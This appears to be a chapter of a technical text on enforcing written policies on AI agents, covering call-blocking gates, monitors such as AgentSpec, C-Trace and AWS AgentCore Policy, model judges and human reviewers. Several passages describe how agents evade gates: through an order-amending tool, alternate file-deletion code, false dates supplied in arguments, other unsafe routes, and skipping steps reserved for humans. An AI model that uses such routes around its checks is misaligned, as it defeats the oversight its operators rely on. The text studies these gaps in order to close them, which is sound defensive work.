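A company that cannot prove how its agent will behave can still control which actions take effect. Under Premise 3, a rule can be covered by a gate, which blocks forbidden actions before they happen. Where a gate works, it gives a stronger guarantee than any test result. For example, a gate could enforce the procurement manual's rule that the buyer may not create a purchase order before consulting the legacy portal.

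### The portal rule, call by call

The model only writes proposed tool calls as text, and ordinary software then runs them. The gate sits between these two steps. For the portal rule, it keeps a list of the items that the agent has looked up in the portal during the current purchase, and follows a short program:

```
consult_legacy_portal(item)
    run the call
    if the portal returns a result, add item to the list

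create_purchase_order(item, quantity)
    if item is on the list, run the call
    otherwise refuse it and tell the agent why
```

Suppose the agent tries to order five monitors for Maya's team without opening the portal, then looks up the wrong item. (The condition about stock would need its own rule.)

| Proposed call | List before the call | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| create_purchase_order(monitor, 5) | empty | refuses |
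| consult_legacy_portal(keyboard) | empty | runs it, adds keyboard |
| create_purchase_order(monitor, 5) | keyboard | refuses |
| consult_legacy_portal(monitor) | keyboard | runs it, adds monitor |
| create_purchase_order(monitor, 5) | keyboard, monitor | runs it |

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let $L_j$ be the list just before step $j$ of the trace of calls that the gate has run. The claim is that every item on the list has an earlier consultation:

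$$x \in L_j \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i<j:\; t_i = \text{consult portal} \,\land\, a_i = x$$

The list starts empty, so the claim holds at the first step. Only a completed consultation adds an item, so if the claim holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Since the gate runs an order only if its item is on the list, every order it runs follows a consultation for the same item.

This argument doesn't depend on the model, so its conclusion still holds if the supplier replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it through a malicious email. Unlike a bound from testing, the conclusion also doesn't depend on a particular mix of requests.

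The guarantee holds only if every call that can create an order passes through the gate. If the agent also has a browser, it might fill in a supplier's web form, and if it can send email, it might ask the supplier for five monitors. The safest arrangement is for the gate alone to hold the password to the ordering system and for suppliers to accept orders only from that system.

The gate's record must also be accurate. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) requires that an enforcement mechanism receive correct and complete input, and that the program it controls be unable to alter the mechanism's state. The gate should therefore add an item to its record when the portal returns a result, and ignore the agent's own claims to have checked. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this principle to consent under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection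 law. Its monitor, C-Trace, accepts a record of consent only from the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form. If a customer writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, the record doesn't change.

A true record can still be out of date. If two agents consult the portal at the same moment, both may find no earlier order and each order five monitors. Each trace satisfies the rule, but the company gets ten monitors. To prevent this, the gate would have to reserve the item after the first consultation or check the portal again when it places the order.

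Finally, the rule must be a correct translation of the manual.

### What refusal cannot enforce

A gate can block an action but can't make an agent take one. Suppose a maintenance manual requires an agent to run a diagnostic after every repair. When a repair ends, the agent has not yet broken the rule, because the diagnostic may be its next call. If the agent then stops, it has broken the rule without making a call that the gate could have blocked.

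Schneider proved a general result about mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Write $\hat{P}(\tau)$ if the rule accepts trace $\tau$. A mechanism of this kind can enforce the rule only if the rule judges each run separately, every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can make a bad beginning acceptable:

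$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; \forall\sigma:\; \neg\hat{P}(\tau'\sigma)$$

Here $\tau'$ is the beginning of a run and $\tau'\sigma$ is the same run continued. Computer scientists call rules with these features safety properties. The portal rule is one, because no later consultation can undo an order that came too early. More generally, Basin et al. (2012) classify access rules that depend on past events as safety properties. The diagnostic rule is not a safety property, because a run that ends with the repair is unacceptable but becomes acceptable after one more call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check such rules only after the run.

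A company can sometimes replace an obligation with a prohibition. After a repair, the gate could refuse every call except the diagnostic. Schneider gives a similar example in which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The agent can still leave the machine untested, just as the seller can still deliver nothing. But the prohibition prevents the agent from starting another job or marking the repair as finished, provided those actions also go through the gate.

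Deadlines cause a different problem, because a gate can't stop time from passing. "Run the diagnostic within ten minutes" is still a safety property, because after ten minutes without a diagnostic the violation is final. Schneider suggests counting steps instead of seconds, because a mechanism can prevent further steps by stopping the program. This would limit how much else the agent does before running the diagnostic, but it wouldn't ensure that the diagnostic runs within ten minutes.

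Some rules can't be judged from one run. Suppose the procurement manual says that an employee's seniority must not influence which supplier the buyer chooses. Any single purchase might look reasonable, and finding a violation would require comparing it with what the agent would have done for an employee of different seniority. Schneider shows that restrictions on information flow are rules of this kind, so refusing actions can't enforce them exactly. A gate could enforce a stricter rule, such as never showing the agent the employee's job title, but this might also block legitimate uses of the title.

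A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce more rules than a monitor that can only refuse calls. For example, it could run the diagnostic itself after each repair. But this requires the diagnostic tool to be available and working, while refusing a call does not.

Premise 4 is much easier to meet for rules that gates can enforce. Separate test results combine into a weak bound, but Schneider shows that several mechanisms used together enforce all of their rules. Twenty correct gates that each see every relevant call therefore guarantee twenty rules with no loss of confidence. They may also leave the agent unable to do anything useful, so any report on a gate needs to include its effect on legitimate work.

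### What existing systems achieve

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response. One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, tell the model to reconsider, or run an action chosen in advance.

With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out hazardous instructions in all ten categories tested. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of such instructions in a category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules, and one reason may be that they also block some harmless actions. For example, one rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, so it would block a harmless pour into a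 sink that nobody had listed.

Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by an agent that writes and runs code, but their table supports that figure only if some programs are excluded. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent planned to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose 58 programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs on tasks about side-channel weaknesses, where a program leaks information through effects such as its timing.

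The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs by hand and allowed 58 (17%) as harmless. These would have been false refusals if the rules had blocked them outright instead of asking a person.

A gate's effectiveness also depends on who writes its rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations by a simulated car, while the hand-written rules prevented all the traffic violations. For the household robot, o1's rules missed about 29% of the hazardous cases (a recall of 70.96%). A gate applies such rules perfectly, but that doesn't help in situations the rules don't cover.

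C-Trace shows why a gate needs a record of earlier events. Kahani and colleagues wrote formal rules for four GDPR principles: consent, use only for declared purposes, collecting no more data than necessary, and erasure. They applied these rules to simulated assistants for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, all running on GPT-4o-mini and configured to carry out requests without refusing. Without any checks, attackers who tried to make the shop's assistant send marketing without consent succeeded every time. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, which examines each message or call separately, let 98% of these attacks through. C-Trace blocked all of them because it could look for an earlier record of consent.

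Across all four assistants, C-Trace let no violations through and blocked no legitimate dialogues when every event was correctly labeled with the kinds of data it contained. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that perfect labels guarantee this result by design, so their test with faulty labels is more informative. When they randomly removed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of the violations of a given type got through. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, C-Trace flagged up to 16% of legitimate dialogues. With half the labels missing, up to 60% of violations got through. The rules were the same in every test, so the errors came entirely from the labels. The 10% is an assumed error rate, and a company would have to measure the real one on its own messages.

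Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that blocks forbidden tool calls by agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release in March 2026. A component called the Gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against rules written in Cedar, a language that AWS designed for access control. The Gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

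Ordinary Cedar rules can't express the portal requirement because they can check only the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. One example in AWS's documentation blocks one tool until the agent has called another, and the portal rule has the same form. A rule can also require both calls to concern the same item, so consulting the portal about a keyboard would not permit an order for monitors.

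Developers can write Cedar rules themselves or have a language model draft them from an English description. An automatic analysis then checks the rules for logical faults. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that can never permit a refund because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example, an editor adds a condition to a ban on discounts for limited-edition products. The new version looks stricter but permits a discount on an order of 73 units that the old version blocked. Such comparisons are useful evidence for change control, but they can't show which version matches the manual.

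*VeriGuard* (2025) relies more on proof before the agent starts. Dantas and colleagues classify it as using theorem proving in an offline phase, much like the Lean-checked rules for the telecom policy. They consider this the highest level of assurance but say it is still limited to agents that work with code.

The other three systems compare as follows:

| | AgentSpec | C-Trace | AWS's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
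| Rule language | event, conditions, response | logical formulas over the trace | Cedar, or Dogwood for rules about history |
| Who wrote the rules | researchers, and o1 in a separate test | researchers | customers, with optional drafting by a model |
| Violations let through | none in ten household hazard categories | none with perfect labels, up to 12% with 10% missing | no rate published with the design |
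| Effect on legitimate work | safe-task success down from 58.62% to 54.26% | none with perfect labels, up to 16% of dialogues flagged with 10% noise | no rate published with the design |
| Added delay | milliseconds | median of 1.8 microseconds per event | no measurement published with the design |

These figures are not a ranking of the systems, because each team chose its own tasks and rules. They suggest that the speed of checking is not the obstacle, since a language model takes far longer to produce a call than these programs take to check it.

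Lost work may be a larger obstacle than the table suggests. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and warn that the evidence comes from a single study. If the result holds elsewhere, the share of unsafe calls blocked is a poor measure of a gate. A company would learn more from the share of purchases that its agent finished correctly without breaking any rule.

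### What proofs of working systems have missed

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs spread over several computers) that had been built with formal proofs of correctness. They found bugs in the assumptions and interfaces around the proofs in all three. A proof about an agent's gate is limited in the same way, because the gate's short program depends on tools, records and settings that the proof doesn't cover.

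One such assumption is that the rule defines the action completely. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, including ways deep inside the system. The purchasing agent, for example, might have a second tool that amends existing orders. It could consult the portal about a keyboard, order one, and then change the order to five monitors, without breaking the rule as the gate applies it. Agents that write code have even more ways around a rule. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by looking for a particular command in the program, but Python has several other ways to delete a file.

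The gate may also rely on facts supplied by the model. AWS's article on Cedar shows a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule reads the date from the tool call's arguments, and the article notes elsewhere that such arguments come from the model. If the model supplies a date from last week for an order from last year, the rule doesn't forbid the refund. To prevent this, the gate would have to take the date from the order database. In the same article, a customer's membership tier does come from a source the model can't alter, a signed login token.

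Rules about an agent's earlier actions require someone to decide where a session begins and ends. In AWS's system, the customer's application supplies the session identifier. If a faulty application starts a new session with every call, the gate has no record of the portal consultation and blocks every order. Employees would probably notice that quickly. But the same fault might go unnoticed under a rule that forbids external calls after the agent has read sensitive data, because the gate would have no record of the reading and would allow the call.

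Settings can disable a correct rule. According to AWS, each rule can be active or in a log-only mode, in which the system evaluates the rule but never blocks a call because of it. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* also describes an option to skip the semantic analysis of new rules. A proof about a rule's text remains valid under both settings, so an assessor has to check the configuration as well as the rule.

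A rule's assumptions still need checking even when several versions of the rule agree. Kahani and colleagues wrote their GDPR rules in three languages. The version that runs in the agent gave the same verdicts as one of the others on all 400 traces compared, and as the third on all 720. This is good evidence that the versions match each other. But the consent rule, as printed, checks only whether someone has previously consented to a given purpose, so it would still permit marketing after the customer had withdrawn her consent.

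These weak points are easier to test than the model because there are fewer of them and they are ordinary software. An engineer can call every tool that might create or change an order, restart the gate halfway through a purchase, and cut its connection to the portal. In each case, the order should fail unless the gate has a valid record of the consultation. The company can also regularly compare the ordering system's list of new purchase orders with the gate's log. If the log is complete, any order by the agent that is missing from it bypassed the gate.

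## Model judges and human reviewers for unresolved cases

A gate can block a purchase order that comes too early, but it can't determine whether the agent misled Maya Torres in a message, or what "out of stock" means in the procurement manual. Premise 3 allows competent judgement to settle such questions. The judgement may come from a person or a model judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether a trace or an answer complies with a requirement. Both make mistakes, and neither can judge some cases until someone supplies a missing record or changes the manual.

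### Why a case stays unresolved

An unresolved case is a test, rule or run for which the automatic methods produce conflicting verdicts or none, so a person must decide. What that person should do depends on why the case is unresolved.

The manual may be ambiguous. In Trace C, the agent ordered five monitors while three were in stock. The trace is complete and both formal rules work as intended, but $R_1$ rejects the order and $R_2$ accepts it. A longer log or a better checker wouldn't settle which is right. Someone has to decide what the manual means and add the answer to it.

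Sometimes the manual is clear but the evidence is missing. If the company has lost the portal's records for Tuesday afternoon, careful reading won't show whether the agent consulted the portal before placing an order that afternoon. The company has to find another record or leave the case undecided.

Even a careful checker can be useless if it lacks evidence. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) showed this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* Their system, EvidenceNet, decides whether a group of AI agents, each in charge of one router, has completed a change to a computer network. They replayed 45 recorded command sequences, 32 of which produced the intended network. A baseline that saw only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, because a router can accept a command without the rest of the network responding as intended. EvidenceNet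 queried the routers again after the change, and its verdicts matched the actual outcome in all 45 cases.

In other cases, the manual is clear and the records are complete, but the tools give conflicting results. Suppose the gate's log lists a portal consultation for the monitor, but a model judge reading the same trace reports none. Anyone can settle this by looking at the log. An engineer should then fix the faulty tool and recheck the other cases it decided.

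These causes are easy to confuse because each can first appear as a disagreement between two tools. A reviewer can check whether the necessary records exist, then ask whether informed readers agree about the clause, and only then look for an error in the tools. MANTRA skips these checks and automatically repairs each conflict as an error in one of the two encodings. If the cause is an ambiguous clause, the repair may encode a reading that nobody at the company has approved.

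### How well model judges detect faults

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether model judges notice bad evidence. They took six sound dossiers, each a file of evidence that a network change was complete, and made four altered versions of each. The first contained an outdated snapshot, and the second attributed some output to a command that wasn't on the approved list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. All these defects were visible in the text.

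Two judges, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each assessed the 30 dossiers three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 defective ones every time. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 defective ones.

The checker's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers wrote it for those four defects and hid its rules from the judges. It would probably accept a dossier with a fifth kind of defect. Still, the comparison is a good reason for a company to write a rule for every fault it can define in advance. A judge told to compare dates might have caught the outdated snapshots, but a program costs less to run and compares them every time. The comparison doesn't show whether judges catch faults that nobody has defined, and Zhang and colleagues say that the benefit of their judge remains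 unproven. Testing it would require unfamiliar, independently labelled evidence that no exact check can settle.

The judges caught none of the 24 defective dossiers. If those dossiers count as independent, each judge probably catches at most 12% of such defects (at 95% confidence). If only the six original dossiers count as independent, the limit is 39%. The experiment is small, and a stronger model than GPT-5.4 mini might do better, but asking the same judge three times clearly added nothing.

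Access rules for cloud services offer a cleaner test, because they are already formal and every request has a definite answer. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) gave language models 587 such policies, each with 10 requests it allowed and 10 it denied, and asked whether each request would be allowed. The reasoning models, which included Grok 3, were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

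The same models explained the policies fluently. Each wrote an explanation of a policy, rebuilt the policy in a new session from that explanation alone, and then explained the rebuilt version. For the reasoning models, the two explanations were 91 to 96% similar by an automatic measure. But the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7% across models. A judge's convincing explanation of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the judge applies the rule correctly.

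*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers tested four coding agents on 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects that have rules for AI-written contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI or running certain tests. Ordinary code determined the facts it could read directly from the trace. For the rest, a model judge answered a short, fixed list of questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and had to cite evidence from the trace for each answer. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of cases to calibrate the judge, and a later human audit of randomly chosen verdicts found no errors. The paper doesn't give the size of the audit. If it covered 30 verdicts, for example, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

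This judge had two advantages over the network judges. It answered narrow questions written in advance, and it received facts that the trace didn't contain. Some agents disclosed that an AI had written the code but signed their work as Claude when they ran on another company's model. The judge marked these disclosures as violations because it was told which model had run, whereas a judge given only the text would have accepted them.

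### True statements that mislead

A language model might catch a kind of error that formal checks can miss. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a statement can follow logically from true facts and still mislead people. Suppose a database records that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. A solver will accept the claim that tariffs will rise for "either France or some other European countries", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But readers take this to mean that the other countries might face a rise too, which the database does not support.

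A purchasing agent could make the same kind of statement. Suppose the records show that Maya's monitor will arrive on Friday whatever she does, and the agent tells her, "If you approve express delivery, the monitor will arrive on Friday." In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so a solver would accept the sentence. But Maya would conclude that the monitor will be late unless she pays extra.

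Chan and colleagues propose that a language model should list the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim $c$. A formal system then checks each one, and the claim's score is the share that the records support:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the records support conclusion $i$ and 0 otherwise. For the express delivery message, the model might list "the monitor will arrive on Friday" and "without express delivery it will arrive later". The records support only the first, so the score is 0.5.

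This division of labour is sensible, since the model predicts how people will read a sentence and the solver still determines what the records support. But Chan and colleagues only propose it and report no experiment. They acknowledge that a model might produce conclusions that no reader would draw. The score would also penalise some harmless statements. For example, "The monitor may arrive on Friday" suggests that it may not, which a solver often can't derive from the records. A company could send low-scoring messages to a human reviewer instead of blocking them.

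### Getting cases to a person

Software outside the agent should decide which cases go to a person, because agents have erred in both directions in tests. Some projects reserve a step for a human, such as implementing the fix or submitting the finished code. None of the four coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested left such a step to a human in any of its 9 or 10 valid runs. After being told which rule they had broken, one agent did so in 3 of 9 runs and the others never did. The samples are small, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%. In MANTRA's customer-service tests, agents often made the opposite mistake and handed over customers they should have served themselves.

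If a conflict between the two encodings remains after five rounds of automatic repair, MANTRA marks the scenario for human review. The reviewer opens a web page that shows the scenario, its checks, the trace that revealed the conflict, the relevant passages and a language model's suggested fixes.

The reviewer can edit either encoding, and automatic repair can't change the edited version. The models may still flag a problem with the edit, but any further change has to be made on the web page. The solver then compares the encodings again, so it can catch an edit that creates a new conflict.

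For Maya's five monitors, the reviewer might see Trace C along with a set of checks that requires the order and a world model that forbids it. If the purchasing department confirms $R_2$, the reviewer changes the world model to allow an order when there is too little stock. Later repairs cannot undo this change, even if the reviewer's decision was wrong. The decision applies only to that world model. MANTRA writes a new one for each sample of passages, so the question can come up again whenever another sample includes the same clause, unless someone has added the answer to the manual.

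Reviewers can also make mistakes because the page shows only the sampled passages, and the answer may be elsewhere in the manual. In the diabetes test, for example, a reviewer who read only the sample would have had no reason to question the cookies.

### The cases that drop out

Anand and colleagues did not use this procedure for their published suite. Of the 703 generated cases, they left out the 406 that MANTRA had not validated automatically. They report that further rounds of repair could have fixed many conflicts, so some of these cases probably needed only more time. But because ambiguous passages caused most of the conflicts, the omitted cases are not a random sample.

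The losses varied widely between manuals. MANTRA validated 71% of the cases from the airline policy but only 26% of those from the much longer cabin-safety handbook. Cabin safety therefore fell from 23% of the generated cases to 15% of the final suite, while the airline policy rose from 11% to 20%. Ambiguity may not explain the whole difference, because the cabin-safety agent has 148 tools, compared with 14 for the airline agent.

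An agent could pass 95% of the remaining tests and still misapply every ambiguous clause. The score can be accurate for those tests, but this selection effect makes it a poor measure of whether the agent follows the manual.

The same effect can hide mistakes in the verdicts themselves. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 runs to judge. Automatic methods decide 900 of them and get 2% wrong, which is 18 errors. People decide the other 100 and get 15% wrong, which is 15 errors. The overall error rate is

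$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 3.3\%$$

If the company reports only the first group, it can claim an error rate of 2%. People decided a tenth of the runs but made nearly half of the errors. They got the runs that the software couldn't decide, so this doesn't mean they are worse judges than the software. If the software had guessed on those 100 runs and got 30% of them wrong, the overall error rate would have been 4.8%.

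The company could also make its software look better without improving any verdict. Suppose it passes another 50 runs to people. The software had got 10 of these wrong, and the people get the same 10 wrong. The software's error rate falls to 8 in 850, or 0.9%, but the company still has 33 wrong verdicts in 1,000. An honest report would give the overall error rate and the share of runs that each method decided.

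### How reliable reviewers are

The 15% in that example is invented, and a real company would have to measure its reviewers' error rate. Researchers more often measure agreement. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. These files contain rules such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base", which means that one part of a program may not use code from another. An automatic checker tested whether the code followed each rule, and the researchers then had to judge whether the checker was right.

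The researchers started with two model labellers, both Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions with different prompts. The labellers agreed only 78% of the time on 40 rules that the code seemed to follow. The disagreements came from situations that the labelling instructions didn't cover, such as a dependency that appears only in a build file. They added decision rules for these situations, and agreement rose to 95% when both labellers judged the same 40 rules again.

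Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the rules had the same correct label. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if the labellers do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree. It rose from 0.39 to 0.72, which is a real improvement but less striking than the 95% figure. The researchers had written the decision rules to fix disagreements on the same 40 cases, so agreement on new cases might be lower. Two sessions of one model can also make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong label.

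These before-and-after figures are for models, so they don't show how much decision rules help people. A human reviewer from outside the study did check some of the final labels, which the paper's first author had set:

| What they judged | Agreement between the two models | Labels the second person accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 51 rules that the checker had flagged as broken | 84% | 96% |
| 40 rules that seemed to hold | 95% | 98% |
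| 35 code changes flagged as breaking a rule | 83% | 97% |

People seem to agree more than models do, but the comparison isn't fair because the models worked separately, while the second person saw the first author's label and a model's reasons for its proposed label before deciding. The high agreement between people may partly reflect how easy it is to accept a plausible answer they have already seen. It is closer to a check for obvious mistakes than to a measure of independent agreement. Trained annotators who labelled contract clauses for Wang and colleagues agreed on 81% of them.

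The second person also checked 40 rules that a model had rewritten in a structured form, and accepted 34. Five of the six disagreements arose because the review sheet left out two relevant fields. As with MANTRA's web page, some apparent errors of judgement were caused by faults in what the reviewer was shown.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which people monitored a simulated flight, and some had a usually reliable automatic aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. MANTRA's reviewers face a similar risk. If the model that wrote both encodings also suggests the answer, and the reviewer accepts it without much thought, the reviewer's decision adds little independent evidence.

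Once the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. An ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Reviewers who know about the bias can still approve a wrong suggestion, so a company's warning to its reviewers is weak evidence of how often they make errors. For most uses of remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second reviewer in Ghimire and Damian's study would not have met that standard, because it requires each person to reach a view independently.

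A company could measure how often reviewers approve a model's wrong suggestions by mixing 40 of them into the reviewers' normal work, much as Zhang and colleagues planted faults to test their judges. It could also hide the model's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

Better information can help reviewers more than warnings do. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes the requests a cloud access policy allows. In one example, a musician wants to make certain songs and lyrics public. The policy first allows access to everything, then denies it to everything except two groups of files. The double negative makes the policy hard to check. The tool computes the allowed requests exactly and uses a language model to simplify the description, so the reader sees the two groups of files directly.

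In a user study, people reviewing changes to such policies were 39% accurate on the hardest sub-task when they read the raw policy and 93% accurate when they used the tool. They also reported less mental effort with the tool, and 88% preferred it. The accuracy gain is for one sub-task, so it doesn't show the average benefit. The tool's simplified description may also be slightly wrong. The tool measures how closely this description matches the exact one, and falls back to the exact one if the match is below a threshold the user sets. A reviewer who sets a low threshold could therefore approve a policy based on an inaccurate description.

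A similar display could help with the procurement manual. The head of purchasing may not understand $s_j < n_j$, but could probably judge a line that reads "3 in stock, 5 requested: agent may order 5".

### Who may interpret the manual

Reviewers can agree on what a clause means and still lack the authority to settle it. For the procurement manual, that authority belongs to whoever may change the manual, such as the head of purchasing. The engineer who runs the tests shouldn't decide alone, because an agent that fails under $R_1$ may pass under $R_2$, and adopting $R_2$ is much less work than fixing the agent. The agent's supplier has the same conflict of interest. Neither party to a contract can impose its reading on the other, and a company's lawyers can only predict how a court would interpret a law. A certificate that depends on one party's reading or a lawyer's prediction should state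 it as an assumption.

Sometimes only the people who wrote a rule know whether they meant it literally. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, at least 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them, usually by older code. The researchers suggest that such rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent that edits an old file could reasonably repair the violation or leave it alone. The text of the rule doesn't settle which the team wants, so an outside reviewer would be guessing.

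An answer from the right person also affects earlier evidence. Suppose the head of purchasing adopts $R_1$ in November. MANTRA's checks are ordinary programs, so the company can easily revise them and regrade its stored traces under the new rule. But the agent also reads the manual, so adding the clarification to it creates a different deployment. The regraded traces show how the old deployment would have scored, but the company needs new runs to learn whether the agent follows the clarified text.

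### Counting the undecided cases

Until someone decides the open cases, the company must choose how to count them. In another invented example, 850 of 1,000 runs comply, 50 break a rule and 100 remain undecided.

| Treatment of undecided runs | Reported compliance |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 850 of 1,000, or 85% |
| Leave out | 850 of 900, or 94.4% |
| Count as passes | 950 of 1,000, or 95% |

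If the other verdicts are correct, the true share for these runs is between 85% and 95%. Leaving out the undecided runs gives the true share only if they comply as often as the rest, which is doubtful if they are the hard ones. It also means that poor records can raise reported compliance. If the logs were so thin that 40 of the 50 violations became undecided, reported compliance would rise to 98.8% without any change in the agent's behaviour. Under the strict count it would stay at 85%.

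Yang and colleagues use the strict count for doubtful verdicts, so a run counts as non-compliant if their judge answers "uncertain" or cites evidence they can't trace. They leave out runs with technical failures, such as crashes, and runs in which the agent found the published solution. Leaving out a crash caused by the test equipment is reasonable because it isn't evidence about compliance. But if the agent caused the crash, leaving the run out could hide a real failure, so the reasons for exclusion need checking as well.

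The strict count is safe for claiming that an agent complies, but not for claiming that it breaks rules. Some projects in the study ban AI contributions, and an agent complies with such a ban only if it declines and gives the ban as its reason. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without submitting anything because it had failed to solve the task or given up. Yang and colleagues count these runs as neither compliant nor violations. Its 0% compliance rate on these projects therefore doesn't mean that it broke the ban every time.

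A company can publish all three counts, along with the reason each undecided run is still open, and let readers choose how to count those runs. If most are waiting for a decision about "out of stock", the head of purchasing may be able to resolve them in an afternoon. Reviewers can't recover information that was never logged, so if most of the runs lack a portal record, the company needs better logs.

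## Combining formal checks, learned methods and human decisions

Suppose the company now has a gate for the portal rule, a suite of solver-checked tests, a model judge for the agent's messages, and a head of purchasing who has settled what "out of stock" means. Premise 4 requires their separate results to combine into a claim about the whole procurement manual. This can fail even if most of the parts work well. A solver or gate will process a language model's earlier mistake as if it were correct input. Two correct results may also concern different systems or different sets of runs, in which case they can't be combined.

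### Where errors enter

Most combined systems divide the work in one of four ways:

| Division of work | What the exact part guarantees | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes rules and a solver checks them | The encodings agree, within the solver's limits | The model misreads the text the same way in both encodings |
| A model extracts facts and fixed rules decide | The verdict follows from the facts and the rules | The model gets a fact wrong, or the rule is wrong |
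| A model acts and a gate restricts it | No call that the gate runs breaks its rule | The rule or the gate's records are wrong, or the agent has a way around the gate |
| A learned monitor picks out runs for people to read | Nothing | The monitor misses a bad run, or the reader misjudges it |

The guarantees exist only if the exact program runs. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used a model to translate accounting and securities rules into the input language of SMT solvers, then put the rules into the prompt of an agent that answers questions about company finances. No solver checks the agent's answers. The full system reached 94.7% factual correctness, and the rules contributed 4.3 percentage points. This is a useful gain, but an agent can misread or ignore a rule in its prompt, however formal the notation, so the result is a test score rather than a guarantee.

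### Letting a model find the facts

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a Fujitsu system that reviews contracts against a company's own guidelines. A language model turns each guideline into a rule that describes a violation, breaks the rule into small facts, and writes a true-or-false question for each fact. When a new contract arrives, a model answers the questions and cites the relevant text. The solver Z3 then checks whether the answers amount to a violation.

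One rule concerns non-disclosure agreements that treat too much information as confidential. In simplified form, a clause breaks it if

$$(W \land \neg M)\;\lor\;(O \land \neg C)\;\lor\;X$$

Here $W$ means that the clause covers written information, and $M$ that this information must carry a confidentiality marking. $O$ means that the clause covers spoken information, and $C$ that someone must confirm this information in writing. $X$ means that the clause expressly waives marking. If the model overlooks a sentence requiring written confirmation, it sets $C$ to false, and Z3 correctly derives a violation from a false fact.

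Malik and colleagues tested the system on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, against 475 verdicts that the company's staff had produced or verified. With GPT-4.1, the system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 73 to 76% when the same model read the guideline and contract and decided directly. Calling everything compliant would have scored 86.5%, so the 93.4% is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that the system missed about 10 of the 64 violations and wrongly flagged about 20 acceptable clauses.

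The researchers also ran each case ten times. The system gave the same verdict all ten times in 97.0% of cases, but the right verdict all ten times in only 92.1%. So in about 5% of cases, or 23 of the 475, it gave the same wrong verdict every time. A company that tested reliability by checking whether verdicts were repeatable would miss these errors.

Some errors may enter before anyone supplies a contract. When the system builds a rule, a model rewrites the guideline to capture its purpose as well as its wording. In the example above, this step added $X$, a condition that was not in the original wording. The addition is sensible, but it changes the company's policy, so a lawyer should approve it. Lawyers can inspect and edit every rule and question.

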